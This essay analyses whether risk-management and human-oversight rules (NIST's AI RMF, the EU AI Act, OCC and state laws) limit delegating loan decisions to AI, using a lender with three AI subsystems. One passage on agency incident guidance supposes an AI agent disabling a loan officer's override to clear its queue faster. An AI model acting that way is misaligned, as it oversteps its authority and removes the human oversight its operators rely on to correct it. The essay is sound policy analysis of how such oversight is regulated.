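# Whether risk-management and human-oversight rules limit the delegation of decisions to AI

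## The question, the rules and the argument that they set no limit

Much of the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of rules on risk management and human oversight. These rules require an organisation to identify and document what could go wrong with an AI system, put someone in charge, and ensure that people can monitor the system and intervene. Two prominent examples are the AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the European Union's AI Act. An organisation that follows either one must still decide how much of its decision-making to delegate to AI. The rules might limit that amount, or they might only regulate how the organisation delegates.

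Delegation here means letting an automated system, instead of a person, make a decision or settle its outcome in practice. A decision often passes through several AI subsystems, each doing one part of the process, such as scoring, filtering or approving. An early subsystem can settle the outcome without formally making the decision.

### A lender with three AI subsystems

Take a consumer lender that processes loan applications as follows:

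- Subsystem A extracts data from the applicant's documents: income from payslips, existing debts from bank statements.
- Subsystem B uses those data to score the applicant.
- Agent C, an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, approves or refuses the loan and sends the letter.

A loan officer can override C. Nothing in the set-up obliges the officer to open any particular file.

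Suppose that A misreads a monthly income of €3,200 as €320. B works correctly from the wrong figure and produces a poor score. C applies the lender's policy to the score, refuses the loan and sends the letter. C formally made the decision, and the officer could have reversed it, but A's error determined the outcome. The officer would have found the error only by comparing the payslip with the extracted figure.

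There is nothing exotic about the case. The US regulator of national banks, the OCC (2026), puts credit decisioning first in its list of the everyday uses of AI that bank examiners should evaluate. (Its document has "super intelligence" where one would expect "AI". A White House order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to make that swap, though existing legal definitions stay as they were, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*.)

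### Steps and limits

A procedural rule prescribes the steps to take but not the result. For example, a sports club might let volunteers pay its bills on condition that the treasurer keeps a list of who may pay and reviews the bank statement every month. The treasurer's duties would be the same whether the volunteers paid one bill a year or every bill the club received.

A substantive limit forbids a particular delegation regardless of the steps anyone has taken. For example, a learner driver may not send somebody else to take the driving test, even if the substitute drives better, carries a signed authorisation and has filled in a risk assessment.

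A rule that prescribes a step can also set a limit. If the club's rule required the treasurer to read each invoice before payment, the volunteers could pay only as many bills as the treasurer had time to read. A required step limits delegation when nobody can perform it beyond a certain degree of delegation. Much of the difficulty with the AI rules comes from steps that may or may not limit delegation in this way.

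The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026 to amend the AI Act, contains both a purely procedural rule and an outright ban. The procedural rule requires organisations to take measures to support "AI literacy" among the people who run their systems, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. An organisation that uses a system for that purpose breaks the law even if its paperwork is in order. The ban does not limit delegation, because it concerns what a system produces rather than who decides, but it shows that the legislators were willing to forbid some things outright.

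### The two frameworks

The American set of rules is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, wrote it under a 2020 act of Congress and released it on 26 January 2023 for voluntary use by organisations of any size in any sector. It has four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (describe the context and what could go wrong), measure, and manage. NIST leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk it is ready to bear to achieve its aims. NIST is now revising the text, according to the main page of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, but version 1.0 is still current. According to a notice above the online edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the agency the task of removing references to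 misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those deletions would not change anything on delegation.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, with duties that start in stages, and it follows the pattern of EU product-safety law. Its preamble, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, refers to the New Legislative Framework, the Union's common rules for marketing products. Under procedures borrowed from that framework, a high-risk AI system (one in a category that the Act lists as risky) must be shown to meet the legal requirements before it goes on sale, a process called conformity assessment. The company behind the system then affixes the CE marking, which also appears on toys, and national market surveillance authorities police what is on the market. A law of this type is meant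 to ensure that products are safe enough to sell, and it does not directly address how a bank or a ministry should divide work between staff and software.

Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers, which are defined in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the official web edition of the Act's definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses a system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional use. The Act also covers providers outside the Union if they place systems on the EU market, according to the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

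If the lender buys B from a software company, the software company is B's provider and the lender is B's deployer. If the lender's own engineers build C and the lender puts it into service under its own name, the lender is both C's provider and its deployer. The loan officer is an employee acting for the lender, and so is neither a provider nor a deployer.

The provider also sets the system's intended purpose, meaning the use it specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. So two parties may shape the human role in a loan decision. The provider of C builds in a way to stop the system, and the lender decides whether anyone will be there to use it. Before the lender first uses a high-risk system to evaluate people's creditworthiness, it must also assess the impact on fundamental rights, as the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha notes in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl.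 and Council of June 13, 2024*.

### When the EU duties begin

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Under the original timetable they would have started on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and a year later for AI in products that already come under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. On 24 July 2026 the European Union published its amending regulation, which moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators delayed the duties because the technical standards, the guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were all late.

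The law firm Cooley (2026) lists credit among the high-risk uses with the 2027 date, so that is the relevant date for the lender. The postponement gives the lender more time but changes little else. Another law firm, White & Case, writes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) that it "does not materially reduce the work required".

However, if a high-risk system is already on the market or in service before the relevant date, its provider and deployer come under the Act's high-risk regime only once the system's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender that started using C in the autumn of 2027 and never redesigned it could therefore run it for years without having to meet the high-risk duties, no matter how many loans it decided. The Act's bans would still apply.

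For AI in regulated products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 when sectoral safety law that protects people at least as well may replace particular duties, potentially including those on risk management and human oversight. This does not help the lender, whose system is in Annex III.

### The argument

Someone who reads the two sets of rules together could reasonably conclude that they put no ceiling on delegation at all. The reasoning runs:

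- Premise 1: the rules prescribe steps, not who must decide.
- Premise 2: an organisation can carry out those steps however much of the decision it automates.
- Conclusion: the rules govern the manner of delegation, not its extent.

The conclusion follows from the two premises. Rules could limit automation in three ways. They could reserve a decision for a person, for instance by allowing only a human to refuse credit. They could require a result that heavy automation cannot deliver. Or they could require a step that becomes impossible past a certain level of automation, like the treasurer's reading of every invoice. Premise 1 excludes the first two, because it holds that the rules contain only steps, and Premise 2 excludes the third.

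The wording of both frameworks gives the argument some support. NIST defines an AI system as one that can generate "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", and the AI Act's definition also includes decisions among a system's outputs and refers to "varying levels of autonomy". Systems that make decisions are therefore an ordinary subject of these rules. NIST even discusses AI that replaces human decision making, and treats it as a measurement problem, in which risk management requires some baseline for comparison.

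The definitions of risk also support this argument. Both frameworks define risk by the probability of a harmful event and the severity of its consequences, with no separate term for who made the decision. If C refuses fewer creditworthy people than the loan officer did, and its mistakes are no worse, handing the decision to C lowers that risk under this definition. Rules based on this definition could therefore favour delegation as easily as they could restrain it.

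Suppose the lender assesses C, documents the assessment, names the officer as overseer and tracks refusals. In the first month C decides a tenth of the applications and the officer decides the rest. A year later C decides all of them. If the argument is right, the lender has a lot of paperwork to update, but these requirements don't prevent it from delegating every decision to C.

The conclusion is only that these rules do not prohibit delegating decisions to AI. The steps they require might still cost so much that a firm automates less than it had planned, and another law may forbid what these rules permit.

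Premise 1 is weakest where a rule requires a particular result. The AI Act requires that the residual risk, the risk that remains after protective measures, be acceptable, and a provider could perform every assessment correctly and find that it is not. NIST's concept of risk tolerance also puts pressure on the premise, as does a passage in the plain-text copy of the framework in AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, under which everyone involved shares responsibility for determining whether AI is "an appropriate or necessary tool" in the first place. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, comes much closer to specifying who must decide, because it regulates solely automated decisions, those with no meaningful human part. A defender of the argument can reply that the GDPR is a different law, but the lender must still obey it.

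The obvious objection to Premise 2 rests on Article 14 of the AI Act, which concerns human oversight, meaning arrangements that let people monitor, understand, override and stop a system in use. If the officer cannot do this for every application that C handles, C may have to handle fewer. The strength of this objection depends largely on whether a second AI system could do some of the overseeing, and on how often human overseers catch a machine's errors, given automation bias, the human tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

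Two further uncertainties affect both premises. First, the Act's duties attach to "an AI system", and A, B and C could be one system or three. If they are three, A may look like a document reader outside the high-risk category, even though the applicant did not get the loan because A left out a zero. Second, the Act sets no numerical thresholds for words like "acceptable" and "effective". A standards committee, the Commission, a national authority or a court could interpret them in a way that turns a required step into a limit on delegation.

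## Risk tolerance in the NIST framework, and when the framework binds

NIST's framework consists of 72 subcategories, sorted under four functions. Each describes a result of sound risk management, such as a documented policy or a tested system. Organisations may work towards all of them or pick some. Only a handful concern the division of work between people and AI, so whether the framework limits delegation depends largely on the wording of those few.

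### The provisions on people and machines

Govern is the function for organisation-wide policies. Under GOVERN 3.2 in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), an organisation has policies to "define and differentiate roles and responsibilities for human-AI configurations", which are arrangements of people and AI around a task. The lender meets this provision whether it writes down that agent C decides and the loan officer may override, or that the officer decides and C advises. GOVERN 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risks, so executives have to answer for whichever arrangement the lender picks.

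Under Map, the organisation describes the system and its setting. MAP 1.5 reads "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented", and MAP 3.5 reads "Processes for human oversight are defined, assessed, and documented". Under MAP 3.5, the oversight must conform to the organisation's own policies under Govern. If the lender's policy is that the officer reads 100 files a month, a process that sends the officer 100 files a month conforms.

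The Measure function comes closest to setting a test that a system can fail. Under MEASURE 2.6, the organisation demonstrates that the system is safe and that its "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". NIST wrote this test for safety risks, and a wrongly refused loan is not clearly a safety risk. But MAP 3.2 also ties the costs of AI errors in general to risk tolerance, so the lender has reason to compare C's mistakes with the limit that the lender itself has set.

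MANAGE 1.1 calls for determining whether the system achieves its purposes and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". The answer can be no, but the possible responses to a serious risk under MANAGE 1.3 include accepting it. The lender may therefore record that subsystem A misreads some payslips and carry on.

Under MANAGE 2.4, the organisation has mechanisms, and people assigned to use them, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. Even a lender that has dismissed all its loan officers and delegated their decisions to C can do this. It has nobody to take over from C, but MANAGE 2.4 does not require lending to continue, so the lender can switch C off and accept no applications until the engineers have repaired it.

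NIST writes in an appendix on human-AI interaction that configurations "can span from fully autonomous to fully manual". It describes AI systems that make decisions autonomously, systems that defer to a human expert, and systems that a human decision maker uses as an additional opinion. C could work in any of these ways. NIST adds that some systems may not need human oversight, such as a model that improves video compression, while others may specifically require it. It gives no examples of systems that require oversight, and it presents the whole subject as one for further research.

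### Who sets the tolerance

NIST says the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". An organisation first follows any requirements set by its regulators, sector or profession. Where there are none, it "should define reasonable risk tolerance" itself. NIST expects risk tolerance to differ between organisations, because their priorities and resources differ, and to change over time.

Imagine a road on which each driver chooses a speed limit, writes it on a card and then has to keep to it. A driver who wrote down 80 and drives at 120 is breaking a rule, and a passenger can point to the card. But the rule sets no common limit for the road, and the driver can write a new card tomorrow.

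The word "reasonable" rules out some risk tolerances, such as a lender's declared willingness to mistakenly refuse every creditworthy applicant. But there is a very wide range between that extreme and a cautious figure, and NIST provides neither a measure of reasonableness nor anyone to check it.

According to the copy of the framework in AGORA, "human judgment should be employed" in choosing the metrics of trustworthiness and their precise threshold values. A lender that let C choose how many wrongful refusals were tolerable would be going against that advice and the provision on executive responsibility. The framework therefore does discourage one delegation, the setting of the limit, but it leaves the lender free to hand over every individual loan decision within that limit.

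### When NIST says to stop

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the online edition of the framework's opening chapter, suggests that not everything depends on the risk tolerance an organisation sets for itself. NIST writes that when an AI system presents unacceptable levels of negative risk, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. Its examples are significant negative impacts that are imminent, severe harms that are occurring, and catastrophic risks.

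A lender cannot remove a severe harm by documenting a high tolerance for it. If C were wrongly refusing thousands of people and some were losing their homes as a result, a lender that followed this passage would stop C, whatever figure it had recorded under MAP 1.5. Premise 1, that the rules prescribe only steps, is therefore false of the NIST framework when taken strictly, because the framework also contains advice about results.

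That advice, however, is aimed at harm, so it limits delegation only where delegation causes harm. The passage does not apply if C decides every application and does little damage, but it would apply to a system that only advised loan officers if its recommendations were disastrous and they followed them. The stop also lasts only until the organisation has the risks under control, and the organisation itself judges when that is.

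NIST comes closer to the lender's problem when it discusses accuracy. It writes that risk management "may need to include human intervention" where an AI system cannot detect or correct its own errors. A cannot detect that €320 should have been €3,200, and neither B nor C receives the payslip. This is a good reason to have a person check, but "may need to" leaves that decision to the lender.

The Playbook, NIST's companion collection of suggested actions, is firmer. In the chapter on *Map*, the framework's second function, NIST suggests that an organisation identify a maximum risk tolerance above which it will not deploy the system, or will retire it early. If the risk is prohibitively difficult to map, the organisation may consider a "no-go". The people who decide should disregard anyone's vested financial or reputational interests, which would be hard for a lender that bought C to save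 on salaries. In the chapter on *Manage*, the fourth function, NIST notes that AI may not be the right solution to a given business problem and suggests a process for considering non-automated methods.

*Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the American privacy advocacy group EPIC, summarises these suggestions as telling organisations to "shift to" non-AI solutions if these remain more trustworthy after the organisation has dealt with the AI system's problems. NIST's own suggestion is to "identify whether" such alternatives exist. A lender could identify one, note that it costs more and deploy C anyway. Even the firmer suggestions are optional, since NIST describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety".

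### The lender with a high and a low tolerance

Suppose the lender tests its three subsystems on 10,000 past applications, which its staff have rechecked by hand. (The figures are invented.) If C decides alone, it refuses 3,000 applicants, 120 of them wrongly. Forty of those errors occur because A misread a document. If an officer compares the documents with A's output before each refusal, the officer catches all 40 and 35 of the others, which leaves 45 wrongful refusals. Before the lender had any AI, its officers made 150.

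The lender could go through the functions in either of these ways:

| Step | High tolerance | Low tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance (MAP 1.5) | 200 wrongful refusals per 10,000 applications | 50 per 10,000 |
| Roles (GOVERN 3.2) | C approves and refuses | C approves, and only the officer refuses |
| Oversight (MAP 3.5) | The officer reads 100 files a month | The officer checks the documents before every refusal |
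| Test result | 120, within tolerance | 120 with C alone, too many; 45 with the officer, within tolerance |
| Decision to proceed (MANAGE 1.1) | Yes, for all applications | Yes, for approvals only |
| Off switch (MANAGE 2.4) | A manager suspends C if the rate passes 200 | A manager suspends C if the rate passes 50 |
| Decisions C makes alone | 10,000 | 7,000 |

Both versions conform. They differ by 3,000 decisions only because the lender chose a different figure for the first row. If it started with the low tolerance and found the officer's work too expensive (3,000 files take 500 hours at ten minutes each), it could raise the figure to 200, record its reasons and let C refuse applicants too, and it would still conform.

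The low tolerance restricted delegation here only because the officer's checks removed errors. The old process, which used no AI, would have failed the same test by a wide margin. If tired officers had overruled C wrongly more often than rightly, a tolerance of 50 would have been a reason to stop them from reviewing the files. Risk tolerance limits expected harm, but whether it also limits the AI's share of the decisions depends on how accurate the people are.

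### How a voluntary framework acquires force

NIST cannot fine anyone for ignoring the framework, but other institutions can attach consequences to it, and lawyers expect them to. *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), an article in the National Law Review, describes the usual path, in which industry adopts a voluntary standard, regulators incorporate it, and plaintiffs' lawyers cite it as evidence of what a careful company does. According to the article, the framework appeared in executive orders, state laws and federal procurement requirements within 18 months of its release.

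In Texas, following NIST's guidance can help a company defend itself in court. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026 and enforced by the state's attorney general, forbids a short list of intentional misuses, such as deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile, a July 2024 supplement to the framework, or with another recognised risk-management framework. The defence rewards good process but doesn't limit which decisions a company can delegate to AI. The Act would hardly affect the lender anyway, because misreading a payslip is not intentional discrimination, and the Act treats a federally insured bank that follows banking law as complying with its discrimination rule.

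Colorado went further in its AI Act of 2024, which covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in consequential decisions, including decisions on loans. Companies that deployed such systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and run a risk-management programme, with the NIST framework as one of the benchmarks. A company that met the statute's requirements was presumed to have taken reasonable care. Most of these requirements were procedural, but the Act also gave people a right to appeal against an adverse decision, with human review if technically feasible. That review could have restrained the lender somewhat, since every contested refusal would have taken up an officer's time, but C could still have made the first decision on every application.

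In August 2025 the Colorado legislature, unable to agree on amendments to the Act, postponed its start date from February to 30 June 2026 so that the 2026 session could reconsider the text. The 2024 version is therefore useful as an example of how a state can give the NIST framework legal weight, but less reliable as a guide to what Colorado now requires of a lender.

Federal agencies have separate duties under Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Its examples include access to credit, so it would cover an agency that made farm loans with A, B and C. The agency would have to test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide suitable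 human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. These duties would apply even if an official signed each decision, because a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

Unlike NIST's framework, the memorandum requires an agency that does not carry out these steps to stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. This can limit delegation in practice. If the agency had too few officials to provide suitable oversight for the number of loans, it would have to hire more, send fewer applications to C or obtain the waiver. How much the requirement limits delegation depends on the meaning of "suitable", which the agency is the first to interpret.

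### Negligence and the bank examiner

In a negligence case, by contrast, a court asks after the harm has happened whether the defendant took reasonable care. American courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care but are not bound by it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings, even though few tug operators supplied radios at the time. A lender could likewise lose despite having followed the NIST framework, or win despite having ignored it, though the framework would probably come up in either trial. The National Law Review article predicts such use of NIST's guidance but names no judgment that relied on it.

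Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the opinion in the tug case, later put the test as a formula. A defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. In the lender's example, the officer's 500 hours at $30 an hour cost $15,000 and prevent 75 wrongful refusals. If each refusal costs the applicant $400, perhaps in higher interest elsewhere, the checks prevent $30,000 of losses, so omitting them would be negligent.

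Now suppose that a simple program can compare the income on the payslip with the salary payments in the bank statement at almost no cost, and that it catches all 40 of A's misreadings. The officer's checks would then prevent only 35 further errors, worth $14,000, which is less than the checks cost. Reasonable care would require the program but no longer require the officer's checks. Negligence law can therefore make a particular delegation unlawful in effect, even if the paperwork is perfect, but it requires only sensible precautions, which a machine can sometimes provide.

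The threat of negligence liability is weaker for loans than this arithmetic suggests. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, and many hold that a lender owes an applicant no duty of care when it processes an ordinary loan application. The argument is stronger where a delegated decision injures someone, as in medicine or transport.

If the lender is a national bank, it also has to deal with examiners from the OCC, whose 2026 framework addresses delegation more directly than NIST's does. The OCC suggests that examiners may classify risk less by technical sophistication than by the potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", meaning how much power to act the bank has passed to the software. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that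 only helps staff with drafts.

The OCC adds that uses with more serious consequences "may warrant greater restrictions on autonomy". An examiner could therefore press the bank to take away C's power to refuse loans, even if the bank's own risk tolerance allows it. But the OCC wrote "may", set no maximum level of autonomy, and told examiners to use their judgment. Banks also do not have to define a separate risk appetite for AI. The document is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, which include C. If B is a conventional scoring model, it comes under the OCC's separate principles for models.

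### NIST's work on agents

NIST wrote version 1.0 before companies could buy an agent like C to work on loan files. On 17 February 2026 it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which the National Law Review article describes as having three parts: industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and identity. The third part, which matters most for delegation, covers how an organisation authenticates an agent, limits its permissions and revokes them mid-task, and whether the agent can acquire more permissions than it started with.

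The low-tolerance lender could use permissions to enforce its policy. It could give C credentials that let it issue approvals but not refusals, so that C could not exceed its role even if something went wrong. A standard for such permissions would make limits on delegation much easier to enforce, but the lender would still decide what the limits were.

In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published ten voluntary practices for incidents involving agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks "with limited human supervision". The agencies assume extensive delegation and advise on monitoring, shutdown, containment and reporting.

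The agencies' definition of a "control incident" follows the same approach. It covers significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls, including controls meant to ensure human oversight. Disabling the officer's override to clear the queue faster would count, but C's refusal of the applicant with the misread payslip would not, since C did what the lender had told it to do. The agencies are concerned with agents that exceed the authority they were given, and they let the operator decide how much authority to give.

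NIST continued this work with two publications in November 2026. NIST (2026) is a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems, open for comment until 18 December. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting with more than 400 participants, and lists dividing responsibility between developers, deployers and users among the remaining tasks. If the lender got A from a software company, that division would affect who is responsible for A's missing zero.

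### The revision of the framework

NIST has renamed its topic page on AI, now called *Super intelligence* (2017), after the White House order on terminology, but the page still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. The notice on NIST's resource site about the framework's revision gives no date or version number. The Playbook will follow once the revision is complete. On 7 April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, not a new edition of the framework. The profile will apply the framework to operators of essential services.

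The White House's instructions to NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion affect one provision on delegation, but only because of its heading. GOVERN 3.2, on the roles of people and AI, is under a category heading about "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes". NIST will have to rewrite that heading or move the provision. The provision itself contains none of the terms to be removed, so NIST could keep its wording.

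## Acceptable residual risk under the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a risk management system. Article 9 is binding, unlike NIST's framework, in which an organisation sets its own risk tolerance. It concerns harm to other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The lender built agent C and uses it under its own name, so it is C's provider and must manage C's risks under Article 9.

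### The steps in Article 9

The text in the European Commission's *Article 9* describes a process that the provider repeats throughout the system's life:

- The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system for its intended purpose. One risk is that C refuses a creditworthy applicant because subsystem A misread a payslip.
- It estimates and evaluates the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Staff might run mortgage applications through C, for example, although the lender built it for small consumer loans.
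- It evaluates any further risks that emerge from monitoring after the system is on the market. A large employer might change the layout of its payslips, and A might start to misread them.
- It adopts "appropriate and targeted" measures against the risks.

The measures have an order of priority. The provider first eliminates or reduces risks through design, "in as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, it then adds controls for the risks it cannot eliminate. It also gives deployers the necessary information and, where appropriate, training.

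The provider must define metrics and probabilistic thresholds, then test the system against them before it goes into service. For example, a lender providing its own system might set a threshold of 100 wrongful refusals per 10,000 applications. If the system then makes 120, the lender cannot claim that the threshold was 120.

Under Article 9(5), the measures must also leave a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. Both judgements are necessary because a dozen sources of error, each tolerable by itself, can together cause too many wrongful refusals.

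### When the answer is not to automate

According to Premise 2 of the argument that the rules set no limit, an organisation can take the required steps however much of the decision it automates. But suppose the lender has taken every measure it can and C still wrongly refuses too many people. Article 9 does not explicitly require the lender to abandon C, but the lender has not met the condition in Article 9(5), and a high-risk system that fails the Act's requirements may not go into service.

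Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, concludes from the final text that the provider should not deploy a system if state-of-the-art measures still leave too much risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, took a similar view of the drafts. They compared AI with medical devices, which must pass an overall assessment of risk against benefit even after the manufacturer has reduced the risks as far as possible. Premise 2 is therefore false as it stands, because there may be a degree of automation at which the lender cannot honestly complete the procedure.

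The lender might not have to give up C altogether. As in the low-tolerance example, it could let C approve loans and leave refusals to the loan officer.

The lender can hardly rely on Article 9(3) to exclude the risk of C's wrongful refusals. That paragraph limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Read literally, it excludes risks that nobody can reduce, so those risks could never make a system unacceptable. But limiting what C may do is a design choice, and the lender could have reduced wrongful refusals by building C without the power to refuse.

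This reasoning has a limit, because the duty to reduce risk by design plausibly extends only as far as is technically feasible while the system still serves its intended purpose. Without that limit, the provider would have to stop an agent from making any decisions, since this is always a feasible way to prevent bad ones, and the Act would forbid the decision-making systems it sets out to regulate. But the provider chooses the intended purpose. Once the lender has specified that C both approves and refuses loans, the duty no longer clearly requires a version that only approves. The lender must then rely on the remaining risk being acceptable.

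### Whether cost counts

The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino trace this wording to medical device law, where the Commission had insisted that manufacturers reduce risks without regard to economic considerations. Some consultants advised manufacturers to put their economic analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought such a strict standard encouraged concealment, and they preferred the European Parliament's amendments of June 2023. The amendments required residual risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", and providers would weigh measures against the system's benefits.

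The final text combines the Parliament's phrase "technically feasible" with the Council's limit to risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate. But it omits "reasonably" before "judged", and Article 9 mentions neither costs nor benefits. Teichmann nevertheless interprets the article through a principle from safety regulation, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". On this interpretation, a provider would have to keep reducing risk until any further reduction was grossly disproportionate to its benefits.

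Whether the officer keeps reviewing refusals could depend on which interpretation applies. Suppose the lender has installed the comparison program from the negligence example, so that C makes 80 wrongful refusals instead of 120. Negligence law would no longer require the officer's checks, because they cost $15,000 and would prevent only $14,000 in losses. Teichmann's test probably still would, since the cost is not grossly out of proportion to the benefit. If cost does not count, the lender would need the officer even if the checks cost $150,000. Article 9 may therefore require more human work than negligence law, but only where that work reduces the harm.

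### Who judges the risk acceptable

A defender of Premise 2 can reply that a provider will rarely be stopped at this step, because it largely decides for itself what is acceptable. Article 9(5) does not specify who judges acceptability or what threshold applies. The draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), leaves the evaluation to the provider. It requires the provider to establish objective criteria for acceptability but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The text may still change, since the German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was open for public comment until 11 November.

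Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found no official method for calculating the risk either in the Commission's documents, from the original impact assessment to recent guidelines. They argue that the Act balances potential harm against the system's purpose and the burden of regulation. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical and safety purposes, even though the intrusion may be just as great in those cases.

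Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking" if providers and deployers control how risk is measured. They mainly worry that systems will escape the high-risk category, but a provider has the same incentive to understate risk when it judges residual risk. They also point out that a probability depends on which event is counted. C's original 120 wrongful refusals were 1.2% of applications but 4% of refusals, and the chance that C would wrongly refuse at least one of 10,000 applicants was close to 100%. All three figures are correct, but a lender that wanted to keep C would probably report the 1.2%.

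Discrimination is even harder to judge. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the Act gives no specific guidance on which types or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable. If 500 of the 10,000 applicants have foreign payslips and receive 20 of the 80 remaining wrongful refusals, their chance of being wrongly refused is 4%, compared with about 0.6% for everyone else. Discrimination law might forbid this difference, but Article 9 gives no figure to compare it with.

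An authority or a court could reject the lender's judgement of acceptable risk, and would probably reject an obviously absurd criterion. But for the wide range of criteria that are merely generous, the provider roughly decides how far Article 9 limits delegation, until an authority or a court overrules it.

### Acceptable risk and trustworthy AI

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that the EU conflates the trustworthiness of AI with the acceptability of its risks. The Commission wanted people to trust AI so that they would use it more, and its 2021 proposal relied on assessments of acceptable risk to make AI trustworthy. Deciding how much risk is acceptable requires a value judgement, and the proposal left most such judgements to developers. For Laux and colleagues, trustworthiness depends on continuing controls,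 communication and accountability, both for the technology and for the institutions that use it, so a developer cannot settle it before the product goes on sale.

They also warn that trust can be misplaced. In a Japanese study they review, people were more likely to prefer an AI-assisted care plan to one made without AI if they were assured that a human was still involved in the decision. The lender could reassure applicants in the same way by mentioning its officer in every refusal letter, even if the officer never opened their files.

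*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* gives a more favourable account, with risk as the basis for proxies of trustworthiness. People who cannot examine a system themselves can rely on its CE marking, and regulators supervise the marking process. This is a good answer to the charge of conflating acceptable risk with trustworthiness, because the first can be evidence of the second. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about who judges, since the marking may rest on the provider's own assessment.

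Article 9 also answers part of the criticism because it requires the provider to keep reviewing the risks after the system is in use, as the 2021 proposal already did. However, the people who bear the risk have no guaranteed say in how much is acceptable. The Parliament wanted providers to involve experts and external stakeholders where relevant, but the final Article 9 does not require this. Laux and colleagues limited their analysis to public institutions, whose decisions people often cannot avoid. A loan applicant can at least try another lender, although this helps little if that lender uses the same software.

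### What the lender would have to write down

Suppose the lender wants C to refuse loans without review. Its list of risks might begin as follows:

| Risk | Measure | Evidence to record |
|---|---|---|
| A misreads a document and C refuses a creditworthy applicant | A program compares the payslip with the bank statement and blocks the refusal if they differ | Wrongful refusals with and without the program |
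| C makes more errors with foreign payslips | The officer reviews refusals in this group | Error rates for this group and for everyone else |
| The data omit something important, such as a new job | C sends borderline cases to the officer | The definition of "borderline" and the errors outside it |
| The applicant cannot tell that C used a wrong figure | The letter states the income used and how to correct it | Whether applicants in a trial notice a wrong figure |
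| Staff use C for mortgages | C rejects loan amounts above a fixed maximum | Tests of the block, and the instructions to staff |
| Errors increase after launch | Staff recheck a monthly sample and suspend refusals if errors pass a threshold | The threshold, the results and who can suspend C |

Under the draft standard, the provider would keep its records in a risk management file. To call the remaining risk acceptable, the lender would need criteria, reasons for them and evidence that C meets them. It would also have to explain why it could not feasibly reduce the risk further, and evaluate all the remaining risks together. A bank may combine this work with any risk procedures it already has under other EU law.

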